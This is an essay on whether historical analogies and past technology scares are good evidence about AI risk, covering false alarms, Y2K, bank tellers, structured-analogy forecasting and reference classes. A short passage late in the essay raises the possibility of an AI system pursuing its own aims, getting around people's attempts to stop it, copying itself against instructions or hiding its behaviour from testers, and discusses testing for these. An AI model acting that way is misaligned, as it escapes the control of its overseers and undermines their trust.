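AI may be more tempting than any of these technologies. Geoengineering's estimated benefits were far larger than annual spending on AI in 2023, which Korzekwa put at roughly $100 billion. But whoever paid to cool the planet could not have charged everyone else who benefited, and Pfizer would have earned little extra from having a vaccine two months earlier. An AI company can charge for what it makes. Korzekwa considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation.

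Nuclear power answers the objection a little better, because someone could have kept part of the gain. Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but that safety rules raised the cost of building plants there about tenfold. Because fewer plants were built, the industry also had less practice at building them cheaply. Korzekwa regards the rules as a grave mistake, so for him the case shows that the public can stop a valuable technology, but doesn't show that it chooses the right ones to stop.

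Another objection is that restraint only delays a technology. Grace replies that people too easily treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. The biologists' pause lasted about two years for many experiments, and meanwhile scientists and officials wrote rules that let the work continue more safely. A pause is worth much less if nobody uses the time. A pause can also do harm, as the long wait for a strep A vaccine shows.

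The objection about sampling is harder to meet. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of restraint. The plausible cases it lists but has not investigated include airships, which were replaced by better aircraft after some terrible accidents. A search for failures of restraint would soon turn up leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades after it had poisoned workers in the 1920s. AI Impacts' cases refute the claim that a valuable technology is always unstoppable, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Unrecorded cases make restraint look too rare, searching for examples makes it look too common, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

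Even a reliable base rate would need adjusting for AI. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says that technologies were easier to give up when they took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, or when they belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and many organisations are building it. Inspectors can recognise a half-built nuclear reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

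Korzekwa adds that the harm from earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. Italy's ban on nuclear power reduced its own waste even though neighboring France kept building reactors. If one powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban in Italy would not protect Italians from a system built in France.

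## Past technology scares as a reason not to prepare

Bans and treaties make sense only if AI is dangerous enough to need them. Many commentators doubt that it is, because people have been frightened of new technologies before and the technologies turned out well. Their argument runs:

1. People feared writing, bicycles, radio and many other new technologies.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

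Most of them conclude that governments should not slow AI down.

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* describes nine panics, from writing to social media, and calls the historical record nearly one-sided. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide to times that can feel unprecedented. In *Free AI* (2026), a Townhall column, John Stossel applies the argument to jobs. He writes that forecasters once said automation would bring 15 per cent unemployment, but automation came and there are now more jobs.

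Dossier drew on Techlashed, an interactive timeline of technology panics that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built in 2026. Maynard's own emphasis is different. The initiative he runs, Future of Being Human, lists the timeline in *Responsible Innovation* alongside work on how to govern AI agents. Its *Designing the technological futures we aspire to* introduces an essay from his Substack on why transformative technology demands responsible innovation, and on the questions people should ask "before it's too late". His interest in those questions suggests that he doesn't think technology scares simply pass.

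### Whether the fears were mistaken

Some of the nine were hardly panics. The fear of writing comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a fable about a king who is offered writing and objects that it will weaken his subjects' memory. WIRED's *The Myth of Technophobia* calls this one of the most "weaponized" examples of hostility to technology. The fable is poor evidence that many Greeks were afraid of writing, because the objection comes from a character and Plato himself wrote it down.

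Calling a fear a "moral panic" also leads readers to assume that it was mistaken. Watters notes in *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination* that people use the phrase to police cultural and political boundaries.

The second premise is ambiguous, because a fear can come true without being a good reason to reject the technology. Critics of the telephone warned that it would kill letter-writing, help criminals coordinate at a distance and let employers reach workers at all hours. The Lesotho Tribune judges that these critics were right, and that people were still right to have telephones. That seems fair, but it doesn't help the case against preparing, because early effort might have reduced the harm while keeping the telephone.

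Dossier's own verdicts are generous. It lists the Reformation among the good things that followed the printing press, but more than a century of religious war followed too. Its only verdict on social media is that "here we all are". This answers anyone who expected civilisation to collapse, but not a parent who thinks social media harms children. Two of Dossier's readers replied that the most recent inventions on the list are still doing damage.

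All nine technologies except the bicycle are ways of recording or communicating, and people mostly feared they would harm memory, morals and family life. The list has no industrial poisons, though people gave early warnings about those too. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. In the 1920s, doctors warned against putting lead in petrol. In 1974, two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

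These warnings proved right, so they would not help anyone argue that technology scares come to nothing. A list of panics contains only fears that its compiler already considers mistaken, so it can't show how often fears are mistaken.

### The coffee argument

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the popular argument that AI will turn out fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine. He could not see how one case was supposed to support that conclusion, and considered several interpretations of the argument.

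Citing past technology scares might serve as an existence proof that people who worry can be wrong. Alexander thinks this adds little, since hardly anyone denies it. He admits he has done something similar, to show that a line of argument can fail and so push people towards a better one.

The story might instead be meant to remind readers of other panics they have heard about. Alexander sees the same device on the other side of the debate, where an expert's failed denial reminds people of other failed denials. Both uses depend on which cases a reader happens to remember. Alexander points out that some prophecies of mass death have come true, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS.

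His readers on Astral Codex Ten suggested others. One thought the real target was expertise, but another answered that coffee's opponents were kings, queens and sellers of alcohol. A third thought the argument worked as a reply to alarm from powerful people who know little about a subject. It doesn't explain why the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are worried. The closer precedent for them would be the Manhattan Project scientists who warned about nuclear weapons.

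Another reader proposed that most threats don't materialise when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed, a rule many people follow in ordinary life. Stossel hints at this when he says that the regulation Anthropic's chief executive wants would slow his competitors too. The rule is sensible when applied to salesmen, but it gives no reason to dismiss people who gain nothing from the warning.

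The strongest defence of the argument is that past scares give a modest reason to discount new ones. Suppose that one new technology in 50 brings a disaster, and that people raise the alarm about that one and about 40 of the 49 harmless ones. The chance of disaster, given an alarm, is then 1 in 41, or 2.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before the alarm. If people panic about nearly every new technology, their panic is almost no evidence of danger, and somebody who knows only that AI frightens people should not be much more worried than before.

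Past technology scares are a good reason to ignore public mood, but they don't tell us how much weight to give specific evidence about what AI systems can do. They are also a weak reason not to prepare, since a 2 per cent chance of a large enough loss justifies a lot of early work.

A narrower version of the argument cites past warnings about AI itself. In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander responds to the complaint that safety researchers worried about AI models that took 10²³ calculations to train, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and nothing terrible happened. He compares these warnings to predictions that Fidel Castro would die in a given year, which could fail repeatedly without showing that Castro would never die.

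One of his readers showed how to calculate the effect of such failures. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. One day without it barely changes the odds, but after 990 such days, the chance that it will happen at all has fallen to about 50 per cent. The calculation requires an estimate of how likely the event is at each point in time, which actuarial tables provide for human lifespans. Alexander agreed that if Castro were still alive at 150, there would have to be another explanation, and a reader then asked what the equivalent would be for AI. Without an equivalent, critics can't say how much each quiet year should count, and people who warn about AI can't say when they would change their minds.

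### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Instead of collecting panics, someone could check whether alleged false alarms were really false. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, did this for 88 cases in which critics said that governments had overreacted. The European Environment Agency later published an updated account by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They judged only four of the 88 to be genuine:

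| Category | Cases | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Ozone depletion, asbestos in schools |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Nobody regulated in response | The MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
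| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm but overlooked another | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Regulators acted against a risk that was not there | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease |

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on journal articles when there was no official review.

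The first condition suits their question of whether precaution leads to needless regulation, but not the argument about panics. No regulator withdrew the MMR vaccine, so the scare over it does not count, even though the fear was mistaken and vaccination rates fell. Some fears in the same category were justified, such as those about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

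Critics also disputed the other categories. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) welcomed the idea of the study but argued that its criteria could label even a non-existent risk as real. For example, the study treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real. The Scientific Alliance, in an article on Cambridge Network, called the confidence threshold a subjective judgement and objected to leaving genetically modified crops as an open question. It also complained that the study treated the MMR scare as unresolved, but the study actually lists it as an unregulated alarm.

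These objections greatly affect the total. If all the unregulated alarms and unresolved cases were false, 47 of the 88 (53 per cent) would be mistaken fears, rather than 4 (5 per cent). The true figure is probably well inside that range.

Neither figure is a base rate for fears in general, because critics of regulation chose the cases. Hansen and Tickner found them by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts, and most came from a few books critical of regulation. If anything, such a collection should contain too many false alarms. Yet it includes two real hazards, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and ozone depletion, the second of which a 1994 book had dismissed. Cox's objections barely apply to these two cases, so the study does show that lists of false alarms need checking.

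Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The European Environment Agency's first volume on the subject consisted entirely of missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Comparing missed warnings that editors selected with false alarms that passed a strict test can't show which mistake is more common.

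The flu scare of 1976, one of the four genuine false alarms, shows why preparing for a threat that never arrives can still be a reasonable decision. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000. The epidemic never came. Including compensation, the programme cost over $200 million.

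The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Ignoring inflation and the value of lives, a $135 million programme was worth its price if it had more than about a 3.5 per cent chance of preventing a loss that size. Experts had good reason to think it did, since every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. But a member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The official in charge reportedly thought it would then take too long to distribute. Still, the suggestion shows that a government can prepare in stages and put off the riskiest step.

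### The year 2000 computer problem

A warning that leads people to prevent the harm can look afterwards like a false alarm. If, for example, 20 of 100 warnings concern real dangers and people avert 15 of those dangers, an observer who counts disasters will find five and conclude that 95 warnings were false, when only 80 were.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. When the date came, very little went wrong.

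There is evidence that the repairs mattered. Programmers found and corrected many real faults, and some of those they missed did harm. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a date error led to wrong Down's syndrome screening results for more than 150 pregnant women.

There is also evidence that much of the money spent on preparation was wasted. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Roughly half of small businesses did nothing, and one Astral Codex Ten reader, who estimated that these businesses made up a quarter of the economy, had expected serious damage and was still unsure why so little happened. Another reader suggested that small firms used standard software that the suppliers had already fixed.

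If that suggestion is right, the unprepared firms are not a fair test of what would have happened without repairs, because they benefited from other people's work. But it would also mean suppliers' repairs were worth far more than many of the checks individual firms paid for.

The argument over Y2K preparation is mostly about *r*, the share of the loss that only early effort could avert. Nobody doubts that the faulty programs existed, but it is uncertain how many of them people could have repaired quickly and cheaply after they failed. People can wait until January to fix a billing program that prints the wrong year, but they need to fix the software for a hospital test before it fails.

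Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that preparation prevented it, so the claim needs separate evidence that the danger was real. This evidence is strong for the ozone layer, because scientists had measured the damage before the 1987 treaty began to remove its cause. Still, one reader on Alexander's blog observed that people who deny climate change cite both ozone and Y2K as false alarms. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the total damage that Y2K repairs prevented.

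### Bank tellers and the choice of end date

People who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys often cite bank tellers. Cash machines were supposed to make tellers redundant, but according to Dossier the number of tellers rose for decades because banks opened more branches. The number did rise, but it later fell. The economist David Autor estimates that there were about 500,000 American tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 in 2008 and about 360,000 in 2022.

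| Period | Change in the number of tellers |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 2010 | Up 10% |
| 1980 to 2022 | Down about 28% |
| 2008 to 2022 | Down about 40% |

The counts come from different series, so small differences mean little, but the later fall is far too large for that to explain. The same case can seem to show machines creating work if the account stops in 2010, or destroying it if the account starts in 2008. Stopping in 2010 was reasonable for someone writing that year, but a writer who does so in 2026 is cherry-picking, or at least has failed to look up what happened next.

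The conclusion depends on whether tellers are measured by number or by share of the workforce, as well as on the dates chosen. Between 1980 and 2010 the number of tellers rose, but more slowly than total American employment, which grew by about 40 per cent, so their share of the workforce was already falling.

Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but for a long time new branches made up for this. Teller jobs fell later, when customers began to bank online and by phone and banks closed branches. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the original fear was right. A forecaster in 1980 who said that machines would soon replace tellers was wrong about the date and partly wrong about which technology would do it. But the prediction that tellers were safe also turned out to be wrong.

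Stossel's claim about total employment is more secure. The number of jobs is a poor measure because the population has grown, but the unemployment rate also supports him, since automation has not brought lasting unemployment of 15 per cent. City Journal's *Why We Shouldn’t Panic About AI* makes a similar case from the mechanised textile industry, which eventually employed far more people than before. Both points are evidence against a permanent collapse in employment, but they show little about what happens to people who lose their trade, as many British weavers did.

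### Thirteen precedents for disaster

Lists of past cases can also support alarm. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller (2026) describes thirteen ways artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. For each, he gives cases from other fields where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. The first is a great inequality of power.

Miller wants to answer people who dismiss worries about superintelligence as fearmongering because it has never existed. His method suits that purpose, but his list can't show how likely the harm is, just as a list of past panics can't show how likely a fear is to be mistaken. Someone who looks for harm caused by unequal power will find plenty of conquests but pass over San Marino, which Italy surrounds and has never annexed.

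The missing probabilities matter more because there are thirteen risks. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 12 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be about 1.3 per cent. Miller's precedents are compatible with either figure. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, since a developer who kept a system under good control would reduce several of them at once.

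Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and Maynard also built much of Techlashed with AI. Finding suitable historical cases used to take wide reading, so a long list at least showed that somebody had done that reading. With AI, anyone can now assemble such a list in an afternoon for almost any conclusion, so its length is even weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

### The reply that AI is different

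People who worry about AI often reply that it differs from the technologies behind past scares. Unlike a bicycle or a radio, a capable enough AI system might pursue its own aims and get around people's attempts to stop it.

In 2026 critics objected that this premise can be used to dismiss any base rate. Whatever history shows, a defender can imagine a future system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds. The defender can also say that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle a sceptic points to, and that today's systems, if they behave well, are not yet the dangerous kind. No evidence from the past or present can then lower the estimated chance of catastrophe, and people who agree on all the facts can still put it at 1 per cent or at 50.

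The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine based on pure reasoning should be even less reliable. This is a good argument against confident predictions about AI, including predictions that it will turn out well.

The objection works against someone who says only that AI is different, because every important technology differs from earlier ones in some way. But it doesn't refute every claim that a technology is different. In 1940, the record of chemical explosives was a bad guide to the atomic bomb, and physicists could explain why from the energy that fission releases. They had identified a specific difference, measured it, and shown how it would change the outcome.

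Claims about AI meet the same standard to varying degrees. People can already test whether a system copies itself when told not to, or hides what it is doing from its testers. A long run of careful tests that found neither behavior would count against the worry. The claim that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacle is much harder to test, and it deserves less weight until somebody says what evidence would count against it.

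How much AI's differences from earlier technologies matter also depends on the question. The history of electricity and the internet is useful evidence about how quickly firms will adopt AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could do all the mental work people do, since neither of those technologies could.

Sceptics must also explain which features make a past technology comparable to AI. Someone who compares AI with the bicycle rather than with asbestos is claiming that AI is more like the bicycle in the ways that matter, and the bicycle's good record can't support that claim.

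## Methods for choosing cases, and how they did when tested

People who compare AI with the bicycle have often stopped looking once they found a case that fitted, and have seldom considered others, such as asbestos. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example of the danger. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

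### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong proposed a procedure that makes experts keep looking:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
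4. The expert lists the likenesses and differences for each case, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and records which of the possible outcomes it matches.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

Experts supply the cases but do not make the forecast, because Green and Armstrong assumed that people know useful things but are bad at combining them.

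They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened, and threw out eight responses from experts who recognised the conflict. Other experts picked an outcome from the same list using their unaided judgement. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telecommunications company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 0 | 8 |
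| Artists occupy a gallery to demand government support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Professional athletes threaten to strike for 55 per cent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| An employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| A manufacturer decides how many plants to build with a costly new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| An appliance maker offers a supermarket chain an unusual sales arrangement | 33 | 38 | 50 |
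| Two countries mass troops in a quarrel over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version, reports the same averages for the two methods as the earlier version. If the methods were equally good, an advantage this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

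Most of the advantage comes from two of the eight conflicts, the athletes and the dam. Without them, the averages are 36 per cent for structured analogies and 31 per cent for unaided judgement. Dropping a method's two best results will always make it look worse, but an advantage measured across eight conflicts shouldn't depend so heavily on two.

The comparison group is also odd, because 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts came from experts who had been asked for analogies and could think of none. In the dam conflict, all eight unaided forecasts came from such experts, so the 92 per cent and the 50 per cent compare experts who knew of a similar case with experts who didn't. The first group may have known more about such disputes. If the 44 forecasts count as attempts to use the method, its average accuracy falls from 46 to about 42 per cent.

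Experts who listed two or more cases did better (56 per cent) than those who listed one (38 per cent). Those in the first group who also had direct experience of the closest case reached 60 per cent, though on only 23 forecasts. Long experience in conflict management did not help, and neither did discussing the problem with colleagues. The experts decided for themselves how many cases to list, so the test can't show whether searching longer improves a forecast or whether better forecasters know more cases.

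One of Green and Armstrong's results goes against the usual advice to use as many cases as possible. When they combined all the cases the experts had listed, using four different rules, accuracy was only 39 or 40 per cent. Listing several cases and then relying on the closest one worked better. Accuracy was lowest when the experts overruled their own cases. In the 22 forecasts where they chose an outcome their analogies did not support, they were right 25 per cent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

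### One vivid case or a weighted set

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to design a school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. When he asked one of them, an experienced curriculum designer, about similar projects, the man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Everyone, including the man who knew how similar projects had gone, had forecast from the details of their own plan, an approach Kahneman called the *inside view*. The *outside view* is a forecast from the record of similar projects.

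In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested two ways of taking the outside view and found, in a study of private-equity investment decisions, that forming a reference class worked better than using a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what appears to be the same exercise. Investors traced the steps of a current deal from beginning to end and forecast its return, with a median forecast of about 50 per cent. They then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest ones.

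The size of the gap is uncertain. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* reports that the investors rated their own deals only 50 per cent higher than outside ones, and lowered their forecasts once they learned this. Neither account gives the return the deals eventually earned. The exercise is good evidence that investors expected their own deals to beat the record, but weaker evidence of how wrong they were.

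The other study forecast film revenues by a weighted average. If past case *i* had the result *xᵢ* and people rate its similarity as *sᵢ*, the forecast is

Σ *sᵢxᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*.

Suppose a planned film resembles three earlier ones that earned $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, with similarity ratings of 8, 5 and 2. Weighting the earnings by similarity gives a forecast of $57 million. A producer who remembers only the hit will expect $200 million. The head of one major studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one comparable film and had never used more than two.

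*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a test in which researchers showed ordinary filmgoers a brief summary of each of 19 widely released films, including its plot and stars, and asked how similar it was to earlier films. Forecasts based on these ratings were on average twice as accurate as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. The test was small, and the researchers were promoting the method, but the filmgoers had an advantage over studio executives because they had no stake in the films.

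The film result seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong's finding that the closest case beat a combination. This may be because the studies forecast different kinds of outcome. Errors in a quantity such as revenue can cancel out when forecasts are averaged, but a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a country bombs a dam, can't be averaged in the same way. The conflict experts also listed only about two cases per forecast, which left little to average.

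These methods should work best for questions about AI that resemble the ones in the tests, such as how fast a certain kind of firm will adopt it. Many firms have adopted many technologies, and researchers can measure adoption the same way each time. But they have no past outcomes to record for the question of whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves.

Both methods also have a problem when used to decide whether to prepare for a disaster. If one in 50 similar technologies caused a disaster, the most similar one was probably harmless, and a rule that copies its outcome would then forecast no disaster. That forecast omits the 2 per cent chance of disaster, on which the decision to prepare depends. For rare harms, the useful result of a structured search is the list of cases and their outcomes, from which someone can calculate a base rate.

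### Listing likenesses and differences

Historians offered an older version of this advice. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, assumed that policymakers would reason from history regardless and, according to The Strategist, aimed to improve how they did it. War on the Rocks says their short exercises were meant to slow the "plunge toward action". Officials first separate what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When someone brings up a past case, they write down how it resembles the present and how it differs. NASA has included the same steps in an outline on using history in decisions.

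The American flu scare of 1976 shows how this might work. Officials knew that the virus resembled the 1918 strain. It was unclear whether it would spread, and they presumed that a new strain meant a pandemic. An important difference from 1918 was that doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients then.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what information would change one's mind. In the same episode, Russell Alexander, the adviser who wanted to store the vaccine, asked his committee this about its view on vaccinating everyone. He asked, for example, whether it would matter when or where new outbreaks occurred. Nobody answered. Neustadt and May thought that pursuing the question would have shown how much 1918 had influenced the decision, and would have made officials distinguish how severe the flu was from how widely it might spread. People on both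 sides of the AI debate could usefully answer the same question about their favourite cases.

Most of the evidence for the practice comes from decisions that went badly without it, and nobody can rerun those decisions to see whether a list would have helped. Green and Armstrong searched for earlier tests in 2004 and found almost nothing on whether analogies improve forecasts, and no test of a structured method. In one related experiment, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who had recalled similar tasks were less over-optimistic and were twice as likely to finish before the time they had predicted.

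The policy researcher Kevin Kohler has applied a similar procedure to AI. He lists the similarities and differences between AI and each of seven analogies: aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission. He does not recommend any of them over the rest, and he argues that no precedent could match AI on all of the fifty or more features that matter for governing it.

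Comparing several analogies helps show which one suits which question. Kohler points out that electrification mostly replaced one artificial source of power with another and never caused much alarm about mass unemployment. So someone worried about jobs would learn more from the First Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced skilled workers, even if electricity is the better guide to how firms reorganise.

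He also checks the facts of the cases. Research in the German records found that a German physicist had worked out that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor and told the army, which chose scarce heavy water instead, mainly for economic reasons. This casts doubt on the popular story that Szilard's campaign for secrecy crippled the German atomic programme by keeping its scientists from learning about pure graphite. People who cite Szilard as a precedent for secrecy in AI research are relying partly on an effect that may not have happened.

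Kohler's comparison produces questions rather than forecasts. There is no record of how societies coped with aliens, brains or neocortices. Even for the historical cases, seven lists of similarities provide no way to combine the answers when electricity and fission suggest different ones.

### Reference class tennis

All these methods depend on someone deciding which cases are similar. When two people keep rejecting each other's reference class and proposing one they consider better, the argument is called *reference class tennis*.

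A government that plans to write its rules around today's leading companies would want to know whether OpenAI, whose ChatGPT created a mass market for AI assistants after 2022, will still lead that market in a few decades. One person might class OpenAI with market pioneers. Only 4 of the 36 pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample (11 per cent) still led their markets. Another person might class it with firms that led their markets during early growth, more than half of which were still leading. Both classes are defensible and both base rates come from the same careful study, but the second rate is about five times the first.

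The two people would have to discuss why pioneers fail, since more data on pioneers would not settle this. If pioneers fail because they enter while the product is still nearly useless, OpenAI looks more like an early leader, since chatbots had existed for decades and ChatGPT was useful enough to attract a huge number of users. If they fail because rivals can cheaply copy what they learned, the lower figure seems more relevant. In either case, the choice of class can be no more reliable than the causal theory behind it.

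McKinsey Quarterly says that using the correct reference class can cut estimation errors by 70 per cent, but this is little help when people disagree about which class is correct. It also advises assuming that there is "nothing new under the sun". *The Outside View's Domain*, a satirical dialogue, mocks that attitude. A character named Plato argues that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, life and death must produce each other in the same way. When his companion replies that the two cases are different, Plato accuses him of inventing differences to escape an obvious generalisation.

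People often claim that their case is different as an excuse for ignoring past cases, as those who run late software projects do. Telling a real difference from an excuse requires some knowledge of what causes the outcome. One suggestion, from an online discussion of AI analogies, is to judge a reference class by how uncontroversial it is. By that standard, similar films are a good reference class for a film, but most classes proposed for AI are still just analogies.

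People who disagree about which class of cases to use can still report both figures. If preparing would be worthwhile at either 11 or 50 per cent, they can stop arguing about the class. If it would be worthwhile only at 50 per cent, they need to resolve that disagreement because the decision depends on it.

### The case for dropping analogies

Some people would rather stop trading analogies. Matthew Barnett's 2024 essay *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* argues that analogies are weak evidence and that opponents can easily answer them with analogies of their own. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of aliens can expect to hear that it is more like the ballpoint pen, a comparison that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has used. Each analogy emphasises what its author already believed about AI, so exchanging them changes few minds. A reader of the essay suggested that people may briefly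 answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, but should then discuss where each one fits and try to build an actual model.

The commenter on Korzekwa's post recommended using physics instead of past technologies. People can cite the Wright brothers as evidence that experts are too pessimistic, or flying cars, which never arrived, as evidence that they are too optimistic. For AI, he suggested studying things like the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information.

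His example of the bomb is strong. When a uranium atom splits, the fragments weigh about 0.1% less than the original atom, and the missing mass becomes energy according to *E* = *mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. Any physicist with accurate atomic masses could calculate that energy.

But the calculation needed a theory that physicists already trusted, and AI has few of those. Courtney and colleagues suggest that a causal model is good enough to replace past cases if you can confidently state a set of "if-then" claims about the decision. McDonald's can do this when it chooses a site for a new American restaurant, but it could not when a public backlash over obesity threatened its whole business. For that problem, Courtney and colleagues suggest that it look at what happened to tobacco and firearms companies.

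AI researchers can make some claims of the restaurant kind. They can estimate fairly well how much better a model will predict text if it is trained with ten times as much computing. They can't say with similar confidence what the model will be able to do, or whether it will pursue aims its makers did not intend. The Landauer limit doesn't help with either question because it concerns only the energy that computing requires.

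Causal models of AI are as disputed as the analogies. Yudkowsky and Christiano read the same history differently because they had different detailed models of how AI would develop. Reasoning only from a model, without past cases, shifts the dispute to the model and removes a way to catch mistakes. Kahneman's colleagues also had a model of their project, yet they underestimated how long it would take. It seems better to choose past cases using a causal model, check the model against those cases, and trust whichever has the better record on similar questions.

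### A worked example

Someone who wants to know whether governments act before a new technology causes its first large harm can easily think of examples either way. Aird's point about sampling applies to all of them, so the person should decide how to choose cases before looking up any outcomes.

The population of cases should be technologies that advanced quickly and could kill many people at once, as AI might. A "large harm" is an accident or attack that kills at least ten people. A government has "acted" if the British Parliament or the US Congress has passed a law to control the technology's dangers. Other definitions would be reasonable, as long as they are not changed after seeing the results.

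**The draw.** A list that somebody compiled for a different purpose is a good place to start. Sempere's 12 technologies with big jumps will do, since he had no reason to favour well-regulated ones. Six of them, including radar and the transistor, have no obvious first large harm. Spaceflight depends on rockets, so the two make one case. That leaves five:

| Technology | Early large harm | Early law | Which came first |
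|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | Oil-well fire in Pennsylvania, 1861 (19 deaths) | Petroleum Act, 1862 | Harm |
| Motor vehicles | Bus crash in Sussex, 1906 (10 deaths) | Locomotive Act, 1861 | Law |
| Aviation | Crash of a German naval airship, 1913 (14 deaths) | Aerial Navigation Act, 1911 | Law |
| Rockets and spaceflight | German V-2 attacks, 1944 | Commercial Space Launch Act, 1984 | Harm |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Harm |

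The law came first in two of the five cases. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent, but it does not support the claim that governments always act in time.

If the first death counts as the harm, neither success still counts as one. A steam carriage's boiler exploded near Paisley, Scotland, in 1834 and killed several people, and an aeroplane crash killed an American army officer in 1908. Neither counts if only American laws are considered, either. Congress passed its first general law on air safety in 1926, seven years after a burning airship fell through the skylight of a Chicago bank and 13 people died. It did not provide for national car safety standards until 1966. A higher threshold for harm would favour governments by giving them longer to act.

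Anyone who concludes that governments usually act too late should also report cases where they acted early. Parliament passed the 1911 law expressly to protect the public from aircraft, two years before any crash killed ten people. American officials issued their guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976 without waiting for a disaster, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country was known to have stationed one there. The last two cases come from a search for counterexamples, so they show only that early action is possible.

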